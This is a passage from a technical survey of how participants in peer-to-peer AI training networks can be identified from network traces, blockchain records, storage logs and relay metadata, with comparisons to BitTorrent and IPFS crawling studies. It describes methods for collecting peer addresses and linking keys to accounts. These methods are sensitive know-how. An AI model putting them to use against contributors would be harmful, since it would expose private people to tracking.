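# Identifying participants in peer-to-peer AI training networks from network traces

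## Training over the internet and what identification means

Decentralised AI training means training one model on computers that belong to many separate people or organisations and communicate over the ordinary internet. Large AI companies train in data centres they own or rent, whereas a decentralised run uses machines from volunteers or from paid contributors, who often earn cryptocurrency. The software has to help these machines find one another, check their work and, in many cases, pay the contributors. These processes leave traces, such as network addresses, payment records and signed statements from chips. Identification is the attempt to work out from these traces which people or organisations are behind the machines.

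Few researchers have measured training networks to find out whether participants can be identified, and much of the evidence comes from older systems such as the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The participation figures below come from the training networks' own developers. The claims about what hosting companies and internet providers can see are based on general knowledge of computing, not on studies of training networks.

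### How peers train together

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts the next word, and works out which way to nudge each parameter to reduce the error. The set of nudges is called a gradient. In a data centre, thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) exchange gradients after every batch of text. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, gives an example in which training a model of 671 billion parameters this way, with uploads at 60 megabits per second, would take about 5,000 years.

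The way round this is to communicate less often. Each peer, meaning a computer or a group of computers run as one, starts from the same copy of the model and trains alone for a number of steps on its own share of the text. It then subtracts its new copy from the one it started with. The difference is the pseudo-gradient, and the peer shares it with the rest of the swarm, the set of peers working on the same run. If the shared model is θ and peer r has reached θ_r after training alone, then

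Δ_r = θ − θ_r, and the new shared model is θ − α × (average of all Δ_r),

where α sets how far the model moves in each round. Take a single parameter that stands at 1.00. One peer moves it to 0.90 and another to 0.96, so their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.04. The average is 0.07, and with α = 1 both peers begin the next round at 0.93.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind. Peers in the run trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed pseudo-gradients. In experiments that Epoch AI reviewed, peers trained alone for 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, although the loss grows as more peers join.

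Some networks split the model itself across machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each GPU machine holds only a slice of the model's layers, while other machines carry intermediate results between slices. Machines with the same slice average their parameters from time to time. Splitting the model lets small consumer GPUs take part, but the machines have to reach one another almost continuously, which gives other participants more to observe.

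An IP address is a number used to direct internet traffic to a device or a whole household. Network address translation (NAT) lets many devices share one public IP address, so a single address may cover all the devices in a flat or a large office. Computers behind NAT often cannot accept incoming connections, so they may need a relay, a server that passes traffic between peers that cannot connect directly. The other peer then sees the relay's address rather than the computer's own.

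A peer ID identifies a machine to the other peers. It is a public key, or a hash (a short fingerprint) of one, and can stay the same when the machine's IP address changes. Peers often find each other through a distributed hash table (DHT), a directory spread across the peers that needs no central server. A wallet address is the public identifier of an account on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is usually open to anyone. Hardware attestation is a signed statement from a chip about what it is and what software it runs. None of these contains a person's name.

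### How large the networks are

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pre-training runs had used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual calculations), about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest frontier models. The biggest active network had roughly 1/300 of the throughput of a frontier data centre.

That network produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that its developers presented in March 2026. It was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives its training compute as 4.8×10^23 FLOP. The model scores close to Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and the newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) compared it to models people were using in 2023 or 2024.

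Several projects have since used larger models, but none seems to have used more training compute. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports training a 100-billion-parameter model for two days on 48 rented GPUs in five US data centres, using only 1.1 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), that is about 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B, and the run was not yet open to outsiders. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, mentions a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines.

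Subnet 3, the part of the Bittensor blockchain network that had hosted Covenant-72B, next planned to train a trillion-parameter model, according to a company blog post, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). There is no sign that anyone has completed that run. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, a 10-billion-parameter model from the same subnet, came from an open competition rather than joint training.

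The largest decentralised run still used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier run. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold, so they would meet in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubted that the trends would last that long, because contributors would have to supply an enormous amount of hardware. No bigger decentralised run has appeared since March, which is consistent with that doubt, though nine months is a short time to judge by.

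Participants' exposure depends more on the number of participants than on the number of operations. Covenant-72B had 24.4 active peers on average. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs, which Cruz prices at about $50 an hour to rent. Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained over 40 days, used 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer GPUs. An earlier public run by the same company, Pluralis, used more than 1,700. The anonymity set, the group within which an observer cannot tell who acted, therefore starts small. It may be a few dozen operators of data-centre hardware in one network and a few hundred hobbyists in another.

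### Four results that all pass for identification

Suppose one person, the payer, rents a GPU server from a hosting company with a credit card. A second person, the operator, logs in from home, installs the training software, chooses the run and collects the rewards in a private wallet. A researcher then finds the server's IP address in a list of peers. This could lead to four different findings, each of which people call "identifying the contributor".

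| Result | Answer in the example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The endpoint | An IP address and port where a peer answered at a certain time | Who owns or uses the machine |
| The host | The hosting company | Which customer rented the server |
| The account holder | The payer | Whether the payer knew about the training |
| The decision-maker | The operator | Whether the operator acted alone or for an organisation |

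Each row requires different evidence. A researcher can get an endpoint from the training network itself and the host from public registers of address blocks. The account holder's name is in a company's private files. The last row requires evidence of conduct, such as log-in records or proof of who controls the peer's key. A researcher who stops at the second row and reports that the hosting company takes part in the run has mistaken the company that rents out the machine for the customer who uses it.

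In this example, the wallet belongs to the operator and the server account belongs to the payer, so anyone who links the two and assumes a single owner will mistake two people for one. An attestation record would identify a chip owned by a third party, the hosting company.

This problem affects even participant counts. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 unique peer IDs on the blockchain and called this a lower bound on the number of participants, since an ID can change owners. But one operator can also hold several IDs, so the count is only a rough guide to the number of people. Similarly, the Pluralis-8B run logged 669 joins, about twice its number of contributor nodes, so counting joins would overstate the number of nodes.

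### Who can see what

The least privileged observer reads only public records and needs no access to the training run. Where a network coordinates or pays its peers through a blockchain, the ledger can show which ID acted and when. In Templar's *checkpoint one*, the developers of Covenant-72B present time-stamped records of contributions as a strength of their mechanism. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* invites readers to watch the transactions of its training network, Psyche, on any public viewer for the Solana blockchain. In the example, this observer might find the operator's wallet and its income. Whether the server's IP address also appears depends on the network's design.

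An observer who joins the run as a peer sees what other participants see. In Agora, nodes have public IP addresses and announce themselves in a DHT every 30 seconds, so a peer can learn where the rented server is and whether it is online. Covenant-72B's peers exchange files through a cloud storage service and don't need to connect to each other, so a peer sees the location of a storage folder. An anonymizing overlay such as Tor would also change what a peer sees, because it hides the sender's IP address from the recipient.

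Service providers are the companies and operators that a contributor relies on: the host, the storage service, the exchange that converts rewards into money, and sometimes a gatekeeper that admits peers to the run. They hold much richer records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists what cloud companies already collect for billing and fraud detection, including chip type, hours of use, power draw and network traffic. The host in the example also has the payer's card details, but it may know nothing about the operator except the address someone logs in from. Each company's records cover only its own customers, and a contributor with a GPU at home has no host.

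That home contributor is more exposed to the internet provider, which knows who subscribes to the line and can see when it exchanges data, how much, and with which addresses, though encryption normally hides the content. NAT in the home router gives no protection, since the provider already knows the household. With the rented server, the operator's home provider sees a connection to a data centre, while the data centre's network provider sees the training exchanges but doesn't know who rented the machine.

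A state can compel the other observers to hand over records, or combine what they hold. It could ask the host for the account and log-in addresses, then ask an internet provider which subscriber was using one of those addresses. Of the five positions, only the state's can regularly reach the third and fourth rows of the table without a leak or a contributor's mistake. But records may have expired or be held in another country, and the subscriber is only the person who pays for the line, who may not be the contributor.

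### Why people want to know

Much of the government interest follows from an argument about oversight in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). The paper distinguishes distributed training, in which a central entity coordinates several distant data centres, from decentralised training, in which a community supplies the computers and no central entity is in charge. Policy papers often conflate the two. Regulators have been able to oversee AI through compute because large clusters are easy to detect and few parties own them. Decentralised training weakens both conditions. Kryś and colleagues fear that powerful capabilities will spread more widely, and that authorities who want to stop a dangerous model will find no operator to hold accountable and no way to shut it down.

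They also describe "compute structuring", in which one actor splits a large run into smaller jobs at different cloud companies to avoid oversight. They write that monitoring how much data a group of machines exchanges, and with which IP addresses, might reveal this, but that doing so would be difficult unless the companies shared information. Unlike in the rented-server example, an investigator of structuring wants to know whether many endpoints belong to one party, and could establish that without identifying any individual volunteer.

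The worry about shutdown is a stronger reason to identify contributors when a run has no other point of control. Large runs currently do have one. Kryś and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that no training protocol was fully decentralised. A year later, Avraham and colleagues said the same of Pluralis-8B, which depended on the company's own machines and on a single gatekeeper that admitted every node. An authority that wanted to halt such a run could go to the company. The case for tracing individuals gets stronger only if networks remove these central parts, as several intend to do.

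Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful. They take no position on whether decentralisation is good or bad on balance, but they say it could check concentrated power and allow the use of private data that never leaves its owner. Those benefits give some contributors a legitimate reason to want privacy.

Contributors also have more ordinary reasons to avoid identification. Someone who runs costly hardware at home and earns a visible income from it may not want strangers to connect the income with the hardware. But network designers need to recognise a peer from one round to the next in order to pay it or shut it out, so removing every lasting identifier would also remove the usual means of dealing with cheats. The validator in Covenant-72B scores each submission, partly to catch peers that copy others. Cruz recalls that the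 network behind Orion-100B collapsed under overload and deliberate attacks almost immediately after its first public launch in June 2025.

The surveys by Rahman and Ansari mention no rule now in force that forbids or limits lending a computer to a training run. The compute-based laws they describe apply to developers. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 covers developers who train with more than 10^26. Covenant-72B's training compute was about 1/20 of the European threshold and 1/200 of the Californian one. A US executive order imposed reporting duties from October 2023 until it was revoked in January 2025, and the UK relies on voluntary testing.

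It is unclear who would count as the developer of a large run that no single party controls. Export controls and sanctions are a separate body of law. The US controls that Ansari describes concern sales of advanced chips to China, and proposed rules would extend them to cloud services. Rules of that kind might apply to a contributor who supplies computing power across a border, depending on the countries and parties involved.

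## What each network design reveals

Each of the five observers (a reader of public records, a fellow peer, a service provider, an internet provider and a state) sees different information in different training networks, mostly because the networks differ in how peers find one another and hand over their work. Two networks can both be open to anyone and pay through a blockchain, yet one publishes its peers' IP addresses while the other exposes them mainly to a storage company.

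The evidence in this section comes from the networks' own code, documentation and technical papers, not from measurements of live swarms. It shows what the software discloses in its normal settings, which a project can change.

### Addresses on the Bittensor blockchain

Bittensor is a blockchain that hosts many subnets, which are separate projects with their own rules and rewards. On some subnets the validators, who score the work, send requests directly to peers, so they need the peers' addresses. Peers publish these by calling serve_axon. According to Bittensor's *serve-axon*, the peer signs the call with its hotkey, and the call writes the peer's public IP address and port to the chain's storage.

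A Bittensor participant has two kinds of key. The hotkey normally sits on the working machine and signs routine actions, such as publishing its IP address. The coldkey holds the money and owns the hotkeys, and a careful owner keeps it offline. The chain publicly records which coldkey owns which hotkey, so anyone who starts from an IP address can find the hotkey that published it, then the coldkey, then every other hotkey under that coldkey. Someone who runs five peers on three subnets under one coldkey appears as a single, unnamed owner.

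In Bittensor's *serving.rs*, the code behind the call, an entry holds the address, the port, a software version and the number of the block in which the peer last updated it. Each hotkey has one entry per subnet, and a new call overwrites it. However, the original call, including the IP address, stays in the block that carried it. This follows from how blockchains work in general. Ordinary nodes may discard old states, but archive nodes and public block explorers keep the history. If a peer moves from a flat to a rented server, the flat's IP address stays in that history. Bittensor also offers a call to stop advertising an address, but it doesn't erase earlier addresses from the history either.

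An entry is good evidence that the holder of a certain hotkey published a certain address at a certain time, but weak evidence that a machine at that address was training anything. The code checks that the hotkey belongs to the subnet, that enough time has passed since the last call, and that the address has a valid format. It doesn't check that the signer controls the address, so a peer could enter a stranger's address, by mistake or out of malice. The code also accepts an address of zero for testing, and a programmer's note from 2021 still lists excluding private address ranges as work to do.

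Not every Bittensor training subnet needs peers to make the call that announces their IP address, so it is too broad to say that Bittensor publishes its contributors' IP addresses. Covenant-72B and IOTA, two Bittensor designs with published technical papers, move their data through cloud storage, which doesn't require a peer to announce an address. Some peers may do so anyway, perhaps because they run standard software that makes the call at start-up. Only the chain's entries for a given subnet can show whether they did.

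### Storage in place of connections

Covenant-72B used the blockchain differently. Its method came from an earlier, smaller run with 1.2 billion parameters. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how each peer created its own bucket, a folder at a cloud storage company, and posted the bucket's read keys to the blockchain. At the end of each round, the peers had a short window to upload their pseudo-gradients, and the validator ignored anything uploaded before or after it. (This description is in the past tense because BlockEden.xyz reports that the founder of the company behind the model announced on 10 April 2026 that he was leaving Bittensor.)

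For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues used Cloudflare's storage service, R2. In each round, the validator picked the best submissions, and all the peers then downloaded them from the R2 buckets.

The chain in this design holds a hotkey and the keys for reading a bucket, but no IP address. Anyone who reads the chain can use those keys, so joining the run gives an observer little advantage. An outsider could see when each peer uploaded in each round.

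A bucket's location can also link peers. The standard address of a Cloudflare R2 bucket contains the customer's account ID, so if two hotkeys with unrelated coldkeys kept their buckets under one account, a reader of the chain could infer a common account holder. Deleting a bucket makes its files unavailable but does not remove its location from old blocks.

Cloudflare is much better placed to identify participants, because every upload and download passes through its machines. It can see the IP address, time and size of each transfer. It also has the customer's email address and normally a means of payment. Lidin and colleagues wrote of the earlier run that anyone could contribute without "approval, coordination, or identification". That was true of the training network, but each contributor still needed an account with a storage company.

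In a swarm with direct connections, a couple of dozen strangers might learn a contributor's address. With storage in between, one company learns it, and that company also knows who its customer is. This is better for a contributor who fears a hostile peer, but it may be worse for one who fears a court order, since a single request to Cloudflare could cover the whole run. The request would have to arrive before the company deletes its connection logs, and the network's design doesn't affect when that happens.

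Fellow peers may also be able to see IP addresses. They download from one another's buckets, and some storage services, including Amazon's S3, can give a bucket's owner a log of each download with the downloader's IP address. The 1.2-billion-parameter run used S3-compatible storage, and a peer with that kind of log could have collected the addresses of everyone who downloaded its work. An assessment of any bucket-based run has to establish what the storage company shows to bucket owners.

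Cloudflare sees the IP address of whichever machine does the transfer. Covenant-72B's peers needed data-centre GPUs, so in most cases that address probably leads to a hosting company. The storage account may lead more directly to an account holder's name.

The payment rule affects identities too. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, a peer's share of the reward was

x_p = (s_p − s_min)² / Σ_k (s_k − s_min)²,

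where s_p is the peer's score, s_min is the lowest score in the run, and the sum covers all peers. Suppose the lowest score is zero and, as a simplification, that scores rise in proportion to the number of GPUs. An operator who runs ten GPUs as one peer earns 10² = 100 units. The same GPUs registered as ten peers earn 10 × 1² = 10 units. The developers chose the square to encourage fewer and stronger peers. A side effect is that counting hotkeys becomes a better guide to the number of operators, and that each operator builds up a longer record under one key.

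### Direct and relayed connections in Psyche

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche, a network whose peers connect to one another. A program on the Solana blockchain keeps the list of participants, and the peers exchange training results through a networking library called Iroh. A peer dials another by its public key, not by its IP address. The key identifies the peer and lets the software check that it has reached the right machine. The data still travel between IP addresses, so dialing by key is not a privacy feature.

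According to Iroh's documentation, each peer keeps a connection open to a relay, which sees the public IP address and port that the peer's traffic comes from. Two peers use the relay to exchange their public addresses, ports and local network addresses. They then send packets to each other at the same moment, so that each peer's router treats the incoming packets as replies and lets them in. If this works, traffic goes directly between the peers; otherwise, the relay carries it.

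A direct connection gives each peer the other's IP address. Peers in a relayed connection receive packets from the relay, but by default they also exchange addresses, because they try to connect directly and must swap addresses before they know whether the attempt will succeed. A peer behind a strict firewall may therefore depend on the relay for the whole run and still have given its public address to every partner. Iroh's developers say a relay-only mode, which would avoid this, is coming.

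Psyche may also leak IP addresses when its peers announce their results. Announcements spread by gossip, meaning each peer passes messages on to its neighbours until everyone has them. Each announcement includes an Iroh ticket, a string of text that specifies what to fetch and from whom. Iroh tickets normally contain the sender's current IP addresses, and Iroh's developers warn that sharing a ticket means sharing those addresses. Unless Psyche strips them out, a peer's first announcement could reveal its IP address to the whole swarm, including peers that never connect to it.

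Nous Research reports that Iroh makes direct connections in about 90% of cases, against 70% for the older library libp2p and 60–70% for BitTorrent's version of the technique. The 90% figure is for Iroh in general, not Psyche, and it counts connections, so it does not mean that one contributor in ten stays hidden. If each connection had an independent 10% chance of falling back to the relay, a peer with three partners would have only a 0.1% chance (0.1³) of relaying all three connections. In practice, the failures cluster because strict firewalls and some mobile networks cause them, so probably a few peers relay nearly everything and the rest connect directly to almost everyone.

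By default, the relays belong to number 0, the company that develops Iroh. A relay's operator can see the keys and IP addresses of the peers connected to it, which pairs exchange data through it, when, and how much. The operator can't read the content or, once a pair connects directly, tell whether the two are still in contact. The company says it does not record which pairs communicate. A training project can also run its own relays, in which case the project can see the same information.

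To make a peer findable, Iroh by default publishes a small signed record containing the peer's key and its home relay on a server that number 0 runs. Anyone who knows the key can look up the record through DNS, the system that translates names into internet addresses. The default record leaves out the peer's IP address but indicates roughly where the peer is, because the home relay is usually the nearest one and the public relays are in the western and eastern US, central Europe and Singapore.

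The lookup also exposes the peer that makes it. Each query contains the key of the peer being looked up and goes by default to the machine's usual DNS server, which for a home contributor is often the internet provider's. The provider could then see which peer keys the household looked up, in addition to the addresses it exchanged data with. If the participant list on Solana includes the same keys, which would be a natural way for peers to learn them, the provider could connect the household to a particular training run.

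The Solana record lasts across sessions. Iroh creates a new key at every start unless the application saves the old one, but reusing a Solana account still links a contributor's sessions. The blockchain also receives proofs of completed work, which are a separate source of evidence. After each epoch (several hundred training steps), some peers upload the model to Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, and send the link to the program on Solana. The link contains an account name. If a peer uploads to its own account, the link ties that username to the peer's activity on the blockchain, whereas a link to the project's account identifies only the project.

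### Logging in to RL Swarm

Contributors to Gensyn's RL Swarm log in before training starts. Each peer runs its own small model and exchanges answers and criticism with the others. Gensyn's *RL Swarm (Paused)* lists no official swarms as running, though communities can still run their own. Exposure now comes mainly from records that earlier contributors left behind.

According to the instructions in Gensyn's *RL Swarm*, a new contributor signs in with an email address or a service such as Google. Alchemy, a company that provides blockchain accounts for other firms' applications, then creates an account and keeps its private key. The training software separately creates a file containing the peer's identity, and the account registers the peer ID on Gensyn's test blockchain. Anyone can see which account registered which peer ID, and Alchemy also knows which email address belongs to the account.

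Gensyn tells contributors with several machines to register each one with the same email address. Each machine gets its own peer ID, but all of them are linked to one account, so a stranger can count a contributor's machines without knowing who the contributor is. A state could get from a peer ID to an email address with one request to Alchemy, without needing an IP address. An email address does not always reveal a name, however. Some contributors also used "one-click" services that run the software for them. Gensyn does not guarantee the same identity arrangements for these services, and the account might belong to the service.

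A peer's identity is stored in an ordinary file, which Gensyn suggests copying to keep the same peer ID on a new computer. One peer ID at two IP addresses can be one person who switched computers. It can also be two people, because anyone who receives a copy of the file takes over the ID and its history.

These registrations are probably less permanent than entries on Bittensor or Solana, because the operators of a test blockchain can restart it, although copies may survive elsewhere. Pausing the swarms does not erase anything by itself.

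A contributor could also upload the trained model to Hugging Face by entering an access token. This reveals a public username and sometimes a profile with a real name. Matching the profile to a peer ID depends on what the upload has in common with the public training record.

Gensyn's documentation does not specify who can see peers' IP addresses. Peers communicate by gossip, which normally involves direct connections to at least some other peers, so those peers could probably see the addresses.

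### A directory that forgets

Pluralis's networks build on Hivemind, an open-source library for training over the internet. Hivemind stores peers' contact details in a distributed hash table (DHT), where entries expire unless the peer renews them. Agora's nodes renew theirs through regular announcements.

In Hivemind, a node's entry in the distributed hash table (DHT) expires automatically after the node leaves, which is nearly the opposite of how Bittensor's address list works. While the entry is live, other participants can read and copy it, so someone who crawls the DHT every day can build a history that the network itself doesn't keep. How well that history tracks a single node depends on how long the node keeps the key behind its peer ID. Hivemind normally creates a new key at each start unless the operator saves the old one, so a peer ID may last for an afternoon or for a whole training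 run.

In Pluralis-8B, the company's gatekeeper could also keep a central record linking each node's IP address to any information required for admission. Contributors who think of such a network as peer-to-peer may overlook that one party can list every participant.

Some contributors also choose to publish their names. BigScience's *Petals*, a volunteer network for running and fine-tuning language models, uses the same library and lists its top contributors on its public website. A nickname that a contributor also uses on other websites can reveal more about them than an address that changes every week.

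### Networks with a central server

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for Bittensor's Subnet 9 in which a central "orchestrator" gives each peer a layer of the model to train and tells it when to share its results. Peers upload intermediate results to storage buckets. Validators repeat part of a randomly chosen peer's work to check that the results match, and the peer does not know when it is being checked. Quinque and colleagues preferred this arrangement to a fully peer-to-peer one because it lets the operators monitor all interactions, which they need to do to pay peers fairly and catch cheats.

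The same arrangement makes the orchestrator the best-placed observer. It communicates with every peer, so it receives their IP addresses, and it has information on what each peer did and when. Peers need not learn one another's addresses, though the caveat about download logs for Covenant-72B applies here too.

Quinque and colleagues write that all data from peers, validators and the orchestrator go to a "globally accessible database", but it is unclear whether the public can access it or only members of the network. If the public can, anyone could follow a hotkey's work step by step. Otherwise, an observer would have to join the network first. Their paper predates the system's release, so the live software may differ.

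CrowdGPT is a recent and much smaller volunteer project. Its *Crowd-v1* model has about 658 million parameters with random starting values. Contributors' computers download the model and train it together through the project's own infrastructure. The servers that collect the results can see where they come from. The model's description covers its architecture and files, but not what those servers record or how long they keep it. Hugging Face, which hosts the files, can see the address behind each download. Its public counter showed 712 downloads in a month, but this is a poor measure of the number of contributors, because one person can download a file many times and never train the model.

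### The designs compared

The table leaves out the state because the state can draw on the information in the other columns. It also leaves out the contributor's hosting company because the company's customer records do not depend on the network design.

| Design | Main identifiers and how long they last | Reader of public records | Fellow peer | Network's service providers | Internet provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
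| Bittensor with serve_axon | Hotkey, coldkey, IP address and port: permanent in old blocks | All of these | The same, and whether the address answers | Depends on the subnet | Traffic with validators |
| Covenant-72B | Hotkey and bucket location: permanent; connection logs: up to Cloudflare | Hotkey, bucket location, upload times | The same; IP addresses only if bucket owners get download logs | Cloudflare: IP address, customer account, transfers | Traffic with Cloudflare |
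| Psyche | Solana account: permanent; Iroh key: one session or longer | Solana account; perhaps Iroh key and nearest relay | Iroh key and usually IP address | Relay: keys, IP addresses, relayed traffic | Partners' addresses; often the keys looked up |
| RL Swarm | Account and peer ID: until the test blockchain restarts; email address: up to Alchemy | Account, its peer IDs, optional Hugging Face username | Peer ID, probably IP address | Alchemy: email address | Probably partners' addresses |
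| Hivemind, as Pluralis uses it | Peer ID: one session or longer; DHT entry: expires soon after the node leaves | Little, unless someone publishes a list | Peer ID and IP address | Gatekeeper: IP address, admission details | Partners' addresses |
| IOTA | Hotkey: permanent; work records: up to the operator | Hotkey; work records if the database is public | Work records; IP addresses only if bucket owners get download logs | Orchestrator: IP address and all work; storage company: IP address | Traffic with orchestrator and storage |
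| CrowdGPT | IP address in server logs: unknown | No known identifier | Unknown | Project's servers and Hugging Face: IP address | Traffic with both |

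## Listing peers and checking that they contribute

A network's design determines which addresses its software discloses, but it takes measurement to find out how many of those addresses an outsider can collect and how many belong to machines that do any training. The measurements below come from BitTorrent, cryptocurrency networks and IPFS, a network for storing files. None covers a training network, and the methods apply to training networks better than the numbers do.

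### How an observer lists a BitTorrent swarm

BitTorrent splits a file into pieces that downloaders pass to one another, so a new peer has to find others with the same file. The original method uses a tracker, a server that keeps a list of addresses for each file. The peer announces itself, and the tracker replies with up to 200 other addresses. An observer can send the same request without wanting the file, and repeat it until few new addresses turn up.

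Connected peers also share information about other peers, a feature called peer exchange. An observer who reaches one peer can learn of others this way, though only secondhand.

The DHT lists a file's peers without a tracker server. Each node has a long random number as its ID, and each file has an ID of the same length. A peer that joins the swarm stores its address on the nodes whose IDs are closest to the file's ID, and peers that join later ask those nodes for the addresses. Kademlia, the design behind BitTorrent's DHTs and many newer ones, measures the distance between two IDs by comparing them bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. For example, 1010 and 1000 differ only in the third bit, which gives 0010, a distance of 2.

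In *Spying the World from your Laptop*, Le Blond, Legout and colleagues (2010) used a single machine to query the trackers of The Pirate Bay, then by far the largest, for 103 days in 2009. Once a day they fetched the identifiers of all the files and kept the 500,000 to 750,000 that people were actively sharing. Every two hours they requested addresses for each of those files until they had at least 90% of the peers the tracker had counted. Each round took about half an hour. By the end they had 148 million IP addresses, linked to 2 billion downloaded copies.

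Those 148 million addresses do not correspond to 148 million people, because many households get a new address from time to time and many people can share one. Le Blond and colleagues examined the 10,000 addresses that appeared in the most swarms and found that most did not belong to a single heavy downloader. For most of them, the number of files rose with the number of ports in use, by two or three files per port, as expected if many ordinary users shared one address. Others belonged to services that pass on strangers' traffic, including 174 exit points of the Tor network, 143 public proxies and 30 commercial VPN servers. Another 1,052 looked like monitors, which joined huge numbers of swarms but never supplied any data. The researchers could confirm only 77 as heavy downloaders, by downloading from them and checking that they used fewer than ten ports.

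The same records could also tie an address to an account name. People post new files on The Pirate Bay under a public login. Le Blond and colleagues joined each new swarm within about a minute and, if they found only one peer there, treated it as the source. Separately, they looked for the address that shared most of the files posted under one login. Together the two methods produced a source address for 70% of new files, and when both produced one, the addresses matched 99.99% of the time. Half of the 20 most active sources used servers at one French and one German hosting company. The server's country was a poor guide to the person's, since of 1,515 files from the French company's servers, only 13 had a label for French in their names and 552 had the word "Spanish".

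BitTorrent's developers added DHTs partly because trackers were easy targets for lawsuits, and some users may also have hoped for more privacy. For *Crawling BitTorrent DHTs for Fun and Profit*, Wolchok and Halderman monitored only the DHT of one BitTorrent program, Vuze. DHT nodes copy their records to neighbours so that the data survive when a machine leaves. The researchers inserted thousands of their own nodes, all running on one computer, and collected the copies. Each crawl caught an estimated 20% of the stored records. In 16 days in May 2010, they saw 10.4 million IP addresses and could match 7.9 million of them to named files.

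Vuze's records expired after eight hours, so the researchers crawled the network every eight hours. Regular crawling would also work for Hivemind, whose entries expire quickly.

### Crawling today's networks

A crawler on a Kademlia network starts from a few known nodes and requests each one's routing table, the list of other nodes it keeps. It repeats this with each new node until it finds no more. Ramirez, Díaz-Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative to Crawlers*, crawled IPFS 12 times a day in April 2026. A crawl took 6 minutes and 48 seconds on average and found about 8,166 nodes that answered in full.

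Ramirez and colleagues also estimated what share of nodes a given country or cloud company hosts, using only the routing tables of a few nodes. They divided the number of matching entries by the total number of entries. If ten tables held 1,690 entries and 338 of them pointed to one cloud company, the estimate would be 20%. With ten nodes, the estimates typically came within 10% of the figure from a full crawl (between 18% and 22% in this example). An assessor who only needs the share of contributors using rented servers can therefore avoid collecting everyone's address.

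*Multiple Sides of 36 Coins* (Kiffer, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) measured 36 cryptocurrency networks over nine months. It crawled most of them and tested whether the addresses it found responded. The table gives daily medians for six discovery networks, so dividing one column by another gives only approximate ratios.

| Network | Addresses found | Active nodes | Share active | Share of active nodes in one typical peer list |
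|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 257,019 | 11,309 | 4% | 1% |
| Ethereum (older discovery system) | 57,806 | 33,318 | 57% | 0.4% |
| Polkadot | 9,386 | 9,151 | 97% | 0.8% |
| Avalanche | 5,290 | 1,581 | 28% | 52% |
| Filecoin | 417 | 411 | 99% | 19% |
| Celestia | 144 | 138 | 96% | 37% |

The differences come largely from how each network maintains its lists. Bitcoin nodes store tens of thousands of addresses they have heard about and share random samples of them, whether or not a node still responds at those addresses. Earlier studies estimated that about twice as many Bitcoin nodes are unreachable from outside as are reachable. Even if the lists included all the unreachable nodes, well over 200,000 entries would be left over, and most of these are probably out of date. Polkadot, Filecoin and Celestia use Kademlia tables, which drop nodes that stop responding.

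The number of lists an observer needs varies as much. Four well-chosen ones covered every active Avalanche node, whereas Bitcoin took 1,278.

A live address can also belong to a different network. Bitcoin Cash, Bitcoin SV and eCash split from one another years ago but kept the same network identifier, so their nodes still store each other's addresses. One public website counted about twice as many Bitcoin Cash nodes as Kiffer and colleagues did, probably because it did not separate the three. To tell the networks apart, the researchers had to connect to each node and ask which software it ran.

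A running total of addresses over several weeks is also misleading, because it grows even when the number of operators doesn't. In every network, more than 90% of the addresses active on one day were usually still active on the next, but over 16 days fewer than half of Bitcoin's addresses stayed active without a break. Some nodes had left, and others had probably just changed address.

### Peers that a crawler misses

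Crawlers find machines that accept incoming connections. Computers behind NAT often don't, and IPFS by default keeps them out of its public directory, which they can query but don't serve to others. A crawl of such a network is therefore complete only for the publicly reachable part, and is more likely to miss home users than data centres.

Other methods can find peers behind NAT. In *Large-Scale Measurement of NAT Traversal for the Decentralized Web*, Trautwein, Ihle and colleagues (2026) set up a stable, well-connected IPFS node. As other nodes added it to their routing tables, peers behind NAT began to contact it during ordinary lookups. Volunteers' computers then tried to reach those peers through relays. In one month, from December 2022, the usable results covered 86,769 networks of such peers, while IPFS typically has around 7,000 public peers online at once. A monthly total is not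 directly comparable with a snapshot, but a crawler evidently misses many peers.

About 70% of the attempts to turn a relayed connection into a direct one succeeded. This rate excludes the roughly 29% of results in which an earlier step had failed or the volunteer's network was unclear, and the volunteers may have had better connections than most people. Failed attempts also expose the peers' public addresses, because the peers swap them before they try to connect, as they do with Iroh. Trautwein and colleagues note that any peer can start this exchange, and that someone could use it to collect addresses systematically.

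### Printers that received infringement notices

A peer list shows only that a person or program put an address on it. Inferring from the list that the address takes part is indirect observation. Direct observation means connecting to the address and exchanging data with it. Piatek, Kohno and Krishnamurthy drew this distinction in *Challenges and Directions for Monitoring P2P File Sharing Networks* after a series of mistaken complaints about their own computers.

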